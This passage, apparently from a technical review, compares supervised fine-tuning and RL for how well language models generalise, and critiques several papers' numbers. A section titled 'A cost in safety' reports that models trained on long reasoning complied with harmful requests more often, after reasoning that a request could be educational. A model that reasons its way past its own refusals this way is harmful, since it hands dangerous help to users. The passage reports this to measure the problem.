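RL also gave the model practice at correcting itself. After a wrong formula, the model tried again with its failed attempt and a checker's message in the prompt. The main SFT data contained only correct first answers. Most of RL's improvement under the card game's new rule depended on these repeated attempts. When Chu and colleagues varied the number of attempts, RL improved the score by 5.99 points with ten attempts but by only 0.48 points with one.

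The researchers then tried SFT on examples that included errors and the checker's messages. Performance under the new rule still declined, and they concluded that the cause was SFT itself, not its data. But this experiment varied only the attempts. Every example still used the same card values, so the model could answer correctly without reading the rule.

### Varying the rule and showing the reasoning

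Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. With the original kind of demonstrations, they mostly saw the same collapse. The Llama model solved 71% of hands under the training rule but none when jacks, queens and kings counted as 11, 12 and 13.

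To find out whether the model had lost the skill or was ignoring the instruction, Lin and colleagues put a new rule in the prompt but scored the answers by the old one. Llama got 68% on cards and 90% on Sokoban, close to its normal 71% and 92%. It could still play both games, but it kept using the training rule when the prompt gave a new one. This makes sense because a sentence that is identical in every training prompt doesn't help predict the answer, so minimising the SFT loss doesn't train the model to use it.

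Lin and colleagues changed the demonstrations in two ways. One change was to vary the rules. For instance, face cards could all count as 8, or they could count as 7, 8 and 9. In Sokoban, they replaced "up", "down", "left" and "right" with random words, which the prompt defined. The other change was to add a chain of thought before each answer. For these, they trained a Qwen3-8B model by RL on the same task, had it write 16 attempts per prompt, and kept the correct ones.

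The results for Llama, in percent, show that the two changes fixed different problems:

| Training | Cards, training rule | Face cards = 5 | Face cards = 11, 12, 13 | Five cards | Sokoban, training rule | Moves renamed 1–4 | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 92 | 0 | 8 |
| SFT, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 | 91 | 91 | 12 |
| SFT, chain of thought | 96 | 91 | 86 | 18 | 99 | 43 | 24 |
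| SFT, both changes | 97 | 93 | 89 | 23 | 99 | 95 | 30 |
| RL after brief SFT | 92 | 87 | 76 | 37 | 43 | 28 | 2 |

Training on varied rules was enough when the new rule only renamed the moves. It also helped when face cards counted as 5, a value that other cards already had in training. But under the 11–12–13 rule that Chu and colleagues used, varied rules alone brought the score to only 6%, while chains of thought alone brought it to 86%. This rule requires calculations with numbers that never appeared in the training hands. Without a chain of thought, the model has to write the formula immediately and can't try out combinations first.

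Lin and colleagues write that varied prompts resolve the failures that Chu and colleagues reported. Their own table supports this for vocabulary changes but not for the original card rule, where the written reasoning made most of the difference.

These scores show that a model trained with the SFT loss can adapt to a new rule. With both changes to the data, ordinary SFT reached 89% on the rule it had previously failed on. But this result depended on RL, since a model trained by RL had written the reasoning. The RL comparison was also weak in Sokoban, where Llama solved only 43% of puzzles even under the training rule. On five-card hands, the RL model did better than the best SFT model.

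The way Lin and colleagues chose their models may make all the methods look better than they are. For each one, they reported the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) with the best average across the tests, including those with changed rules. Answer-only SFT typically improved briefly on changed instructions before it collapsed, so its results depend heavily on when training stops. A developer who doesn't know how the rules will change can't choose a checkpoint this way.

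Training on a single rule doesn't explain why RL was less vulnerable, because Chu and colleagues also trained their RL models on one rule. One possible reason is that RL changed the model less. Lin and colleagues tested a related idea by adding a penalty to SFT for moving the weights away from their original values. With the strongest penalty, Llama solved 48% to 67% of Sokoban puzzles with renamed moves, compared with none after plain SFT. But its score under the training rule fell from 92% to 77%, and in the card game the same penalty reduced that score from 71% to 15%. Keeping the model close to its starting point preserved some ability to follow instructions, but it reduced performance under the training rule much more than varying the demonstrations did. Hou and colleagues found that changes to the SFT data could also close the gap with RL in mathematics.

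### More questions than in training

A task can also become longer while its rules stay the same. In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to answer several questions in one session by searching Wikipedia. At each turn, the agent updates a summary of what it has found and then either searches again or gives its answers. The software deletes most of the earlier text, so the agent must include in its summary anything it will need later.

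Both the SFT agent and the RL agent started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The RL agent trained only on sessions with two questions. The SFT agent learned from sessions that GPT-4o had completed, with one, two or three questions. Each correct answer earned one point. The table also gives the average per question, which makes sessions of different lengths easier to compare:

| Questions | SFT, total points | RL, total points | SFT, per question | RL, per question |
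|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.410 | 30% | 41% |
| 2 | 0.433 | 0.709 | 22% | 35% |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.976 | 22% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.626 | 1.120 | 16% | 28% |
| 6 | 0.088 | 1.630 | 1.5% | 27% |
| 8 | 0.027 | 1.870 | 0.3% | 23% |
| 16 | 0.000 | 1.900 | 0% | 12% |

The RL agent generalised to sessions much longer than the two-question ones it was trained on, but its accuracy per question fell from 41% to 12% as sessions grew longer. Its total number of correct answers rose only because there were more questions, and it was hardly higher with 16 questions than with eight.

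The SFT agent's performance fell sharply between four and six questions. If it had kept its four-question accuracy, it would have scored about 0.94 points on six questions, ten times its actual score. Compounding errors could contribute, but such a sudden drop suggests an additional cause.

One possible explanation is the scoring rule, which gives an agent zero for the whole session if the number of answers doesn't match the number of questions. If the SFT agent tended to stop after three or four answers, as in its demonstrations, it would score zero on a six-question session even if those answers were right.

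Zhou and colleagues also changed the turn limit at the same point, from six turns for sessions with up to four questions to 20 for longer ones, and every search result included a reminder of how many turns were left. A model trained on short sessions may have done worse because the higher numbers were unfamiliar. The RL agent handled the same change despite being trained only on two-question sessions, so it was more robust in some way, but these scores can't show whether it was better at counting answers, managing its summary or using extra turns.

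The training data may also have contributed to the SFT agent's collapse. The SFT agent saw a wider range of session lengths than the RL agent, so a narrower range can't explain the collapse. But it learned from GPT-4o's sessions, whereas the RL agent learned from its own and received a score for them. GPT-4o may have been a poor teacher for tasks in which the software deletes earlier text. In a separate shopping task, its average reward fell from 25.5 to 13.8 when text was deleted in the same way. Training with the SFT loss on the RL agent's successful sessions would have helped to separate the effect of the teacher from that of the loss.

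Other agents in the study show that RL is neither necessary nor sufficient for handling longer sessions. Search-R1, which another group had trained by RL on single questions, scored 0.452 with two questions but only 0.064 with eight and 0.009 with 16. RL didn't prevent this drop, though Search-R1's memory also worked differently because it kept its full search history. The standard instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, with no training on this task, scored 0.97 with eight questions under MEM1's prompt and deletions. That is 36 times the SFT agent's score, so a model of this size can manage eight questions without RL on the task.

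### Sound steps or the look of reasoning

Chains of thought made a large difference in the card game, but a student model might copy only the appearance of reasoning, much as earlier students copied ChatGPT's confident style but not its knowledge. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* by damaging the demonstrations in different ways.

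SFT can teach long reasoning with little data. After training on 17,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct improved from 16.7% to 56.7% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. When the solutions came from another teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, LoRA worked about as well as full fine-tuning. Changing a small number of weights can therefore affect more than style, at least in a capable model.

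For the experiments with damaged data, Li and colleagues took 4,618 correct solutions from QwQ and created several altered versions. They trained the same Qwen model on each version and averaged its scores on four mathematics tests:

| Demonstrations | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
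| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 67% of reasoning steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| 67% of reasoning steps deleted | 53.5% |
| All reasoning steps deleted | 49.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a solution matters and that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. The difference between the results for shuffled steps and wrong answers supports the first claim, but "minimal" is too strong. Correct solutions raised the average by 9.6 points, while solutions with wrong answers raised it by 6.4, a third less. A solution with a wrong answer can also be sound until its last step, so the student model may still train on mostly good reasoning.

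When a program replaces 70% of digits with random ones, the correct digit is still the most likely one at each position. Suppose the correct digit is 7 and each replacement is drawn from 0 to 9. The 7 is left unchanged 30% of the time and drawn by chance another 7%, so it appears 37% of the time, while each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. A model that picks the most likely token would therefore write 7. When the program replaces every digit, all ten are equally likely and the information is lost. This would explain why the average fell from 62.0% to 2.7% between 70% and 100% replacement. The student could also do arithmetic before training, so it didn't need to learn it from the demonstrations.

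After training on solutions with 67% of the steps deleted, the student used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much. Its average score was lower than before training, so it had copied the style of careful reasoning without solving problems better. Removing the sentences with those words from otherwise intact solutions lowered the score by only 3.3 points. The student benefited from sequences in which each step followed from the ones before it, including steps that found and corrected mistakes. When every such step was missing and only the polished final explanation remained, it did worse than with no training.

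Small differences in the table may be noise. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the model trained on 20% random digits scored lower on it (30.0%) than the one trained on 50% (36.7%). But the finding about wrong answers has held up in further tests. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compared training on correct and incorrect solutions across four student architectures. Training on incorrect solutions remained competitive, including with solutions from other teacher models and on newer mathematics and programming tests.

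A correct final answer is also weak evidence that the steps are right. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) examined student models with 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters on three question-answering datasets. Final accuracy was highest on one dataset after training on incorrect steps with correct answers, on another after training on correct steps, and on the third after training without any steps. Only 2.5% of responses on one dataset and 22.6% on another had both a correct answer and correct steps. A developer who wants to rely on the steps therefore has to check them separately.

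### Demonstrations that SFT does not learn

Chu and colleagues define memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples. In one of their tasks, however, SFT struggled even with the training rule. When the cards appeared as images, none of ten additional SFT runs with different settings exceeded a 30% success rate. They suspect that SFT fitted the many reasoning tokens in each answer at the expense of the few that identify the cards. It could underfit the lamplighter's stop marker in the same way.

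Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, looked for this problem in ten SFT datasets. After the training loss had levelled off, they tested each model on its own training examples. They turned every example into a multiple-choice question, with the demonstrated answer as the correct option, and asked the model five times. An example counted as unlearned if the model chose correctly less than 20% of the time, which with five attempts means never. On average, 15.3% of examples were unlearned.

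They identify five causes and tried a remedy for each:

| Suspected cause | Remedy | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The base model lacks necessary knowledge | More pretraining on relevant documents, then SFT again | 9.4 to 14.1 points |
| The base model is confident in a conflicting answer | More pretraining on verified information | 1.6 to 2.8 points |
| Training examples contradict one another | Remove errors and put conflicting examples in separate batches | 2.5 to 2.9 points |
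| Later training overwrites earlier examples | Shuffle the data and repeat examples from subsets that decline | 1.2 to 1.5 points |
| Rare or complex examples get too little training | Add passes over the data until validation results stop improving | 1.8 to 1.9 points |

Extra passes over the SFT data made little difference when the model lacked background knowledge. This gives developers a reason to find out why an example fails before training for longer.

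The gains in the table are weaker evidence of why SFT failed than they may appear. To address missing knowledge, Xue and colleagues added about 20 retrieved documents on each unfamiliar subject to the pretraining data. These documents could improve test scores even if missing knowledge was not why SFT had failed on the original examples. The gains are also in overall accuracy, which doesn't directly measure how many of the unlearned examples the model went on to learn.

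The multiple-choice format can both overcount and undercount unlearned examples. A model may be able to write a good definition but choose the wrong letter when several definitions look plausible. It may also guess correctly. With four options and five independent guesses, a model that knows nothing about an example would choose correctly at least once about 76% of the time, and the example would not count as unlearned. Real guesses on the same question are seldom independent, so the effect is probably smaller, but 15.3% is still only a rough estimate.

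Many of the tests cover common sense or facts in medicine, law and finance, so they provide little evidence about reasoning chains of 10 or 20 steps. The study also does not compare fine-tuning with RL. Its clearest contribution is showing that a low training loss does not guarantee successful learning. A developer can check for this by testing the fine-tuned model on the demonstrations it was trained on and examining each failure.

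## Tests of whether training on mathematics improves other reasoning

The tests with changed rules used a task that the model had practised. In a broader test, researchers train a model only on mathematics problems and compare its scores on science, programming, planning and instruction following before and after training. Mathematics suits this design because its answers can be verified, which provides a reward for RL and a way to filter SFT demonstrations.

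After training on mathematics, a model's score in another subject may fall because the model has lost an ability, or because it now answers in a form that the scoring program can't read. The second problem probably affected several of the results below.

### A comparison that favoured RL

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics with either SFT or RL. For SFT, they used solutions with long chains of thought written by the larger Qwen3-32B and kept only those with correct final answers. RL rewarded correct final answers. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), which reuses this training data, reports 40,000 demonstrations for SFT and 48,000 problems for RL.

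| Test | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| HeadQA (healthcare) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
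| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| MC-TACO (common sense) | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |
| HaluEval (spotting invented claims) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

The SFT model nearly matched the RL model in mathematics and science, and did slightly better in planning. It got worse at programming and at all four tests in the bottom rows, which need little reasoning. Its average on those four fell from 45.7% to 21.1%, while RL raised the average to 53.2%.

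RL's lead over SFT on the four other reasoning tests is smaller than the paper reports. Huan and colleagues give RL's average as 60.0%, but its four scores average 51.0%, compared with 45.3% for SFT. Programming accounts for about four-fifths of RL's lead over SFT.

The HaluEval score is also suspicious. The questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing should be right about half the time, and a score of 2.3% probably means that the model isn't giving answers the scorer recognises. When Ren and colleagues trained the same base model for one pass on similar solutions from the same teacher, it scored 76.0%. They did find a drop on IFEval, from 64.2% to 54.3%, so the loss in instruction following is better supported.

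Huan and colleagues also surveyed more than 20 published models and found that those trained with RL carried their gains over to other subjects better than those trained with SFT. However, the models also differ in many ways other than training method. The transfer index is also awkward, because it divides the relative change on other tests by the relative gain in mathematics. A second SFT model, trained on solutions without long reasoning, scored −250% on the index for the four tests that need little reasoning, compared with −41% for the SFT model in the table, even though its average on those tests was higher (29.0% against 21.1%). Its index was lower largely because it had gained so little in mathematics.

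To explain the losses, Huan and colleagues compared the models' internal activations and token probabilities before and after training. Both changed more after SFT than after RL, which fits the idea that SFT disturbs abilities the model already has. But on the tests that need little reasoning, their measure of activation change was 38.2 for the SFT model and 36.9 for the RL model. That difference is too small to explain why the SFT model's scores halved while the RL model's rose.

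### One pass over the data or eight

Ren and colleagues suspected that such experiments had stopped training too early. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with solutions by Qwen3-32B. Each solution reached the correct final answer and was at most 16,384 tokens long. After one pass over the data, the results were similar to those of earlier experiments, with large gains in mathematics, small gains in science and programming, and a loss in instruction following. After eight passes, the score on AIME 2024 had risen from 14.7% to 66.0%, on GPQA-Diamond from 44.1% to 63.3%, and on IFEval from 64.2% to 68.9%.

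The scores fell steeply before they rose. These are averages over three training runs:

| | Before training | A quarter of one pass | One pass | Eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.7% | 24.3% | 48.3% | 66.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 41.8% | 29.3% | 46.1% | 63.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5% | 15.5% | 42.0% | 54.5% |
| IFEval | 64.2% | 35.6% | 58.2% | 68.4% |
| Tokens per GPQA-Diamond answer | 1,000 | 23,300 | 17,000 | 9,000 |

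(The paper gives the base model's GPQA-Diamond score as 44.1% in one place and 41.8% in others.)

The last row suggests why. A quarter of the way through the first pass, the model wrote 23 times as much as before on science questions, and its answers to IFEval prompts averaged 28,300 tokens. The limit was 32,768, so many answers probably ended before reaching a conclusion. In one example from early in training, the model kept returning to an equation it couldn't solve and ran out of tokens. By the end of training, it made a mistake on the same problem, found the mistake by solving the problem a second way, and corrected it. Part of the recovery therefore comes from learning to end its answers, but the final scores are well above the starting ones, so the model also became better at solving problems.

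Longer training could help because the model sees each solution repeatedly or because it gets more updates. Ren and colleagues tested this with two runs of 640 updates each. One made eight passes over about 2,500 solutions, and the other made a single pass over all 20,000. The run on the smaller set scored higher on AIME 2024 (61.7% against 48.0%) and GPQA-Diamond (59.9% against 46.8%). Clear overfitting appeared only when they doubled the number of passes, doubled the learning rate and held it constant throughout training.

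Not every model regained its instruction following. After eight passes, Granite-4.1-8B had improved from 7.8% to 43.8% on LiveCodeBench but dropped from 55.2% to 42.3% on IFEval. InternLM2.5-20B also ended lower on IFEval, down from 51.1% to 46.9%. The evidence that SFT on mathematics can improve other reasoning is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leaves the rest of a model's behaviour intact.

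Ren and colleagues also ran RL on the same problems with the same number of updates. SFT did far better on AIME 2024 (66.0% against 19.7%) and better on GPQA-Diamond (63.3% against 51.2%). This is weak evidence about RL in general, because Huan and colleagues had reached 55.7% on AIME 2024 with RL from the same base model. Ren and colleagues caution against ranking the two methods on this result, since they used different amounts of computing and RL is sensitive to reward design.

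### What the demonstrations contain

Eight passes over poor data don't produce these gains. Ren and colleagues kept the model and the training schedule fixed and changed only the demonstrations:

| Demonstrations | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Long reasoning, then a worked solution | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
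| The same worked solutions alone | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| NuminaMath solutions to the same problems | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Long reasoning on an arithmetic game | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

NuminaMath is a public collection of human-written solutions, which are often short and sometimes skip steps. Training on them lowered all four scores, including the mathematics score. An experimenter who used only this dataset could easily conclude that SFT doesn't generalise.

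Ren and colleagues attribute these drops in performance to the quality of the solutions, but familiarity may also have contributed. Qwen3-32B wrote the other worked solutions, and its style is probably more familiar to a Qwen base model than that of human authors. The experiment can't separate the effects of quality and familiarity. The loss function alone can't explain the drops, since every run in the comparison used the same one.

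In Countdown, the arithmetic game, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The game contains no algebra, geometry or science, but its demonstrations show the model trying a combination, checking it and going back. Training on them nearly tripled the AIME 2024 score and raised the GPQA-Diamond score by nine points. The gain from long reasoning therefore doesn't depend entirely on the mathematics in it.

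Transfer also works in the other direction, from programming to mathematics. After the same amount of training on programming solutions with long reasoning, the model scored 60.3% on AIME 2024, not far below the 66.0% it reached after training on mathematics.

### The same data with weaker models

A model needs some ability of its own to benefit from these demonstrations. Ren and colleagues trained four Qwen3 base models on the long mathematics solutions:

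| Parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 5.7% → 5.0% | 14.3% → 9.4% | 35.0% → 33.7% |
| 4 billion | 11.0% → 30.7% | 14.6% → 37.9% | 49.2% → 47.7% |
| 8 billion | 12.0% → 47.7% | 39.7% → 48.5% | 54.8% → 56.6% |
| 14 billion | 14.7% → 66.0% | 44.1% → 63.3% | 64.2% → 68.9% |

The smallest model never got past the stage of writing overlong answers. Even after eight training passes, its answers on AIME 2024 averaged 29,900 tokens, close to the limit. On one problem it found the right candidates early, then wrote dozens of times that it should check them but never did.

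The small model's failure depended on the demonstrations as well as its size. When it was trained on the worked solutions alone, its GPQA-Diamond score rose from 14.3% to 27.1% and its IFEval score from 35.0% to 40.6%. Long reasoning was too hard for this model to learn, but shorter answers still helped it. A developer with a small model has reason to try shorter demonstrations before giving up on SFT.

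A model's size is only a rough guide to its ability. InternLM2.5-20B has more parameters than any other model in the table, but it scored only 1.7% on AIME 2024 before training. Training on Countdown raised its score to just 2.3%, while training on the long mathematics solutions raised it to 16.7%. Ren and colleagues suggest that Countdown teaches procedures such as searching and checking, which help only if a model already knows enough mathematics to apply them.

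### A cost in safety

The training that improved reasoning also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues gave them 300 such requests, on subjects including weapons, fraud and malicious software, and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. The 14-billion-parameter model complied fully with 20.0% of the requests before training on long reasoning and 53.7% after. Two other models also complied more often after training.

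Nothing in the training data was about harmful requests. Training on the worked solutions alone raised the rate only to 23.3%, a difference of ten requests, which could be due to chance. Both datasets contain the same problems and final solutions, so the long reasoning must have caused most of the increase.

The base model often answered dangerous requests with a short refusal. After training on long reasoning, it tended to note the danger, reason that the request could serve an educational purpose, and then answer with a few warnings. Ren and colleagues found phrases typical of such excuses in 6.3% of answers before training, 31.0% after training on worked solutions and 67.3% after training on long reasoning. They suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including its own tendency to refuse.

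The count is weaker evidence for that explanation than it appears, because an answer qualified if its reasoning contained more than two of the listed phrases, and longer reasoning has more room for them. The comparison with RL has no safety scores, so it is unclear whether SFT is worse for safety than RL that produces equally long reasoning.

A developer who trains for reasoning can't assume that safety will improve along with the other scores, and should test it separately.

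### Giving SFT as much data as RL

Hou and colleagues tested whether SFT matches RL when given as much data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,400 mathematics problems and measured its average score on 12 tests outside mathematics. RL with eight rollouts per problem raised this average from 33.8 to 43.8.

They then trained the same base model with SFT on answers from two sources. One was Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. The other was the model that RL had just produced. They increased the amount of data in steps:

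- One correct answer for each problem that the source could solve, or about 15,000 answers, gave an average of 34.9 with Qwen3-14B's answers and 38.7 with the RL-trained model's.
- Leaving out problems that the model had never solved during RL reduced the set to about 10,000 answers, but slightly improved the results outside mathematics.
- Using as many correct answers per problem as RL had produced, about 39,000 in all, brought SFT close to RL.
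- Adding about 98,000 answers with wrong final results, for a total of about 138,000, brought SFT level with RL. With the RL-trained model's answers, the average was 43.7.

As in the earlier experiments with damaged demonstrations, a solution with a wrong result can still contain useful reasoning. This may explain why wrong answers help even though the SFT loss makes them more likely. Hou and colleagues had two language models grade 10,000 wrong answers from each source, and the models judged the intermediate steps correct or mostly correct in 82% to 91% of them. When the researchers replaced about 10,000 of the wrong answers with new correct ones, the average was almost unchanged at 43.4.

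Training on more data also takes more computing, so the researchers repeated smaller sets until the computing matched. For example, three passes over the 39,000 correct answers did worse outside mathematics than one pass over all 138,000. New answers therefore helped more than repeated ones. This seems to conflict with the finding that eight passes over 2,500 solutions beat one pass over 20,000. The results may differ because long exploratory solutions take several passes to learn, while answers from an RL-trained copy of the student are already close to what the student would write.

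The best result, 44.4 compared with RL's 43.8, came from a mixture of 90% answers from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B. Hou and colleagues present this as SFT generalising better than RL, but the results support a tie better than a win for SFT. Each score has a standard error of about 0.4 from the choice of test questions alone, so the difference could easily be chance. They also didn't repeat the training with different random seeds. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the same mixture scored 41.3, below RL's 42.5, and the best mixture was half and half, at 42.6.

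### Rarely used methods

Hou and colleagues propose that more answers per problem help because they contain more ways of solving problems. They used a language model to label the methods in each answer, such as factoring, proof by contradiction or counting in two ways, and found 138 methods. A few are very common and many are rare. Hou and colleagues call the rarest fifth "tail methods". A dataset with one answer per problem covered 101 of the 138 methods, and one with eight answers per problem covered 132.

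Part of this increase follows from the definition, because a method counts as covered only if it appears at least 100 times. A method used in 0.3% of answers appears about 45 times in 15,000 answers and about 410 times in 138,000, so it crosses the threshold without becoming more common.

In a better test, the training data excluded answers that used the rarer methods. The resulting model used those methods 455 times on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 550 times for a model trained on the full range of methods. The number of correct answers that used them fell from 108 to 40. The training data thus affected which methods the model used and how well it used them.

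These numbers are too small to explain the main result, though. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so if each model answered the full test once, 68 more correct answers would raise its score by about 0.6 points, while the larger dataset raised the average over all 12 tests by five points. Rare methods may be a sign of more general variety that helps, but the counts don't show that these methods caused most of the improvement.

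The paper also includes a proof for a very simple model, a one-layer transformer. Each question has K correct answers, and each answer depends on a different clue in the prompt. RL rewards every correct answer equally, so the model learns to use all the clues. With SFT, the model learns a clue reliably if the corresponding answer makes up at least 1/log K of the demonstrations for that question, but not if that share is 1/K or less. For K = 1,000, those thresholds would be about 14% and 0.1%.

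The proof shows how SFT could neglect rare methods while still answering every training question correctly. But it assumes that pretraining has already linked each clue to its answer, so training only has to direct attention to the right clue. The thresholds apply to a method's share of the data, which doesn't rise on average when more answers are drawn from the same source.

### Scores below the level of guessing

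MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing should score about 10%. Hou and colleagues report a score of 1.1% after SFT on one correct answer per problem from Qwen3-14B. The scorer probably couldn't find an answer in most of the model's replies, because they ended in an unexpected format or never finished. Failing to learn science would not by itself put a model so far below chance.

The appendices include no check of answer format, but other scores support this explanation. Every SFT model that got at least half its training data from Qwen3-14B scored below 4% on MMLU-Pro, while its scores on most other tests were ordinary. The base model scored only 9.2%, although Ren and colleagues measured 34.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. RL's increase to 45.7% may therefore also come partly from producing answers that the scorer could parse.

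MMLU-Pro and a variant called MMLU-Pro+ make up two of the 12 tests, and they affect the comparison greatly. Leaving them out gives these averages for the experiment with one correct answer per problem:

| Training | All 12 tests | Without the two MMLU-Pro tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, answers from the RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70% from the RL-trained model and 30% from Qwen3-14B | 40.1 | 44.5 |
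| SFT, answers from Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 41.7 |

The two MMLU-Pro tests accounted for about 70% of the gap between RL and SFT trained on Qwen3-14B's answers. On the other ten tests, SFT trained on a mixture of sources with one answer per problem was already within 0.2 points of RL.

This makes the effect of more data harder to interpret. Raising the two MMLU-Pro scores to RL's level would by itself add 3.7 points to the average for SFT on the RL-trained model's answers, about three-quarters of the gain from the larger dataset. The averages for the larger dataset don't show whether the extra answers taught the model to reason better in other subjects or mainly to finish its answers in a readable form. A simple check would be to count the replies with an answer the scorer could read, and to have a person or another model grade the rest.

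### Whether SFT can do without RL

Even if the scores are taken at face value, SFT matched RL only with datasets that consisted largely of answers from a model that RL had already trained on the same problems. With 138,000 answers from Qwen3-14B alone, SFT reached 36.7, compared with 43.8 for RL. The gap was smaller with Qwen3-8B-Base, where SFT scored 39.7 and RL scored 42.5.

Hou and colleagues didn't train on correct answers from the original base model. Doing so would have shown whether SFT needs RL to find good solutions or only needs answers in a style close to the student's own. Other experiments that bring the data closer to the model address this question more directly.

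The eight-pass experiment depends less on RL, since Ren and colleagues didn't apply RL to the student before SFT. Its demonstrations still came from a strong reasoning model, and the results were similar with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which its developer had trained with RL. As in the card game, SFT can pass on reasoning that RL helped to produce. Here the student also applied that reasoning to subjects the demonstrations didn't cover.

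## Measurements of unwanted outputs during and after fine-tuning

The 14-billion-parameter model that became more willing to help with harmful requests was trained only on mathematics. The games company that wants its assistant to stop using slurs therefore can't assume that training it on polite demonstrations will be enough. Such training raises the probability of polite replies, but the probability of a slur can rise or fall.

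### How a good example can help a bad answer

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a player's message. A friendly joke has a probability of 0.3, a similar joke that ends in a slur has 0.2, and an unrelated list of links has 0.5. The model computes a score for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. When a small training step changes the scores, the log-probability of the bad joke changes by

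Δ log P(bad) ≈ Δ score(bad) − Σ P(answer) × Δ score(answer)

The sum runs over all three answers, so it is the average change in score. An answer becomes more likely only if its score rises by more than that average.

First assume that training can adjust each score separately. An SFT step of size η on the good joke raises its score by (1 − 0.3)η, or 0.7η. It lowers the other two scores by η times their probabilities, which is 0.2η for the bad joke and 0.5η for the links. The average change is

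0.3 × 0.7η − 0.2 × 0.2η − 0.5 × 0.5η = −0.08η

The log-probability of the bad joke therefore changes by −0.2η + 0.08η = −0.12η. It falls although nothing in the loss refers to it.

A real model computes all its scores from the same weights. Suppose the two jokes share a style feature, the good joke also has a feature of its own, and the links have neither. Each feature has one weight, which adds to the score of every answer that has the feature. A step on the good joke raises each of its features' weights by η times the probability of the answers *without* that feature. The style weight rises by 0.5η and the good joke's own weight by 0.7η. The good joke's score therefore rises by 1.2η, the bad joke's by 0.5η and the links' not at all. The average change is now

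0.3 × 1.2η + 0.2 × 0.5η = 0.46η

and the log-probability of the bad joke changes by 0.5η − 0.46η = +0.04η. Both jokes gain at the expense of the links.

The good joke gains far more (0.74η), and with further steps the bad joke soon starts to lose probability. The bad joke rises more before this decline if the whole style starts out rare, as it would in a base model that seldom writes like an assistant. If the jokes start at 0.03 and 0.02, the bad one rises to about 0.05 before it declines. If the model has no feature that separates the two jokes, their ratio stays at three to two, and the bad joke rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

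### Rejected answers that became more likely

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, looked for this effect in a real model. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small base model, on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of paired assistant replies in which people marked the one they preferred. They trained it only on the preferred replies and measured the log-probability of the rejected ones during training.

The probabilities of preferred and rejected replies rose together, and rejected replies were sometimes the more likely of the two. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the SFT loss, which has no term that penalises rejected replies. The three-answer example suggests that this is only part of the explanation. When each answer had its own score, the bad joke lost probability without any penalty, so preferred and rejected replies must also have something in common for both to rise. In HH-RLHF they have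 a lot in common, because both answer the same prompt in the style of a chat assistant.

The pilot shows that SFT on good replies can raise the probability of worse ones, but not that the model misbehaved more often. A rejected reply is just one that people liked less, and it may be harmless. The researchers also tracked the probability of particular replies, each of which is extremely unlikely, rather than how often the model writes something bad. For example, a base model might insult people mostly in the language of internet forums. After SFT it could insult them far less often overall, even if one insult phrased in the style of an assistant became more likely. To find out whether the model misbehaves more often, someone would have to sample replies before and after training and count the bad ones.

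### What a penalty changes

The example with a shared style also shows what happens when training lowers the bad joke instead of raising the good one, or does both at once. These are the changes in log-probability after one step, as multiples of η:

| Training step | Good joke | Bad joke | Unrelated links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the good joke (SFT) | +0.74 | +0.04 | −0.46 |
| Lower the bad joke | −0.04 | −0.34 | +0.16 |
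| Do both equally | +0.70 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

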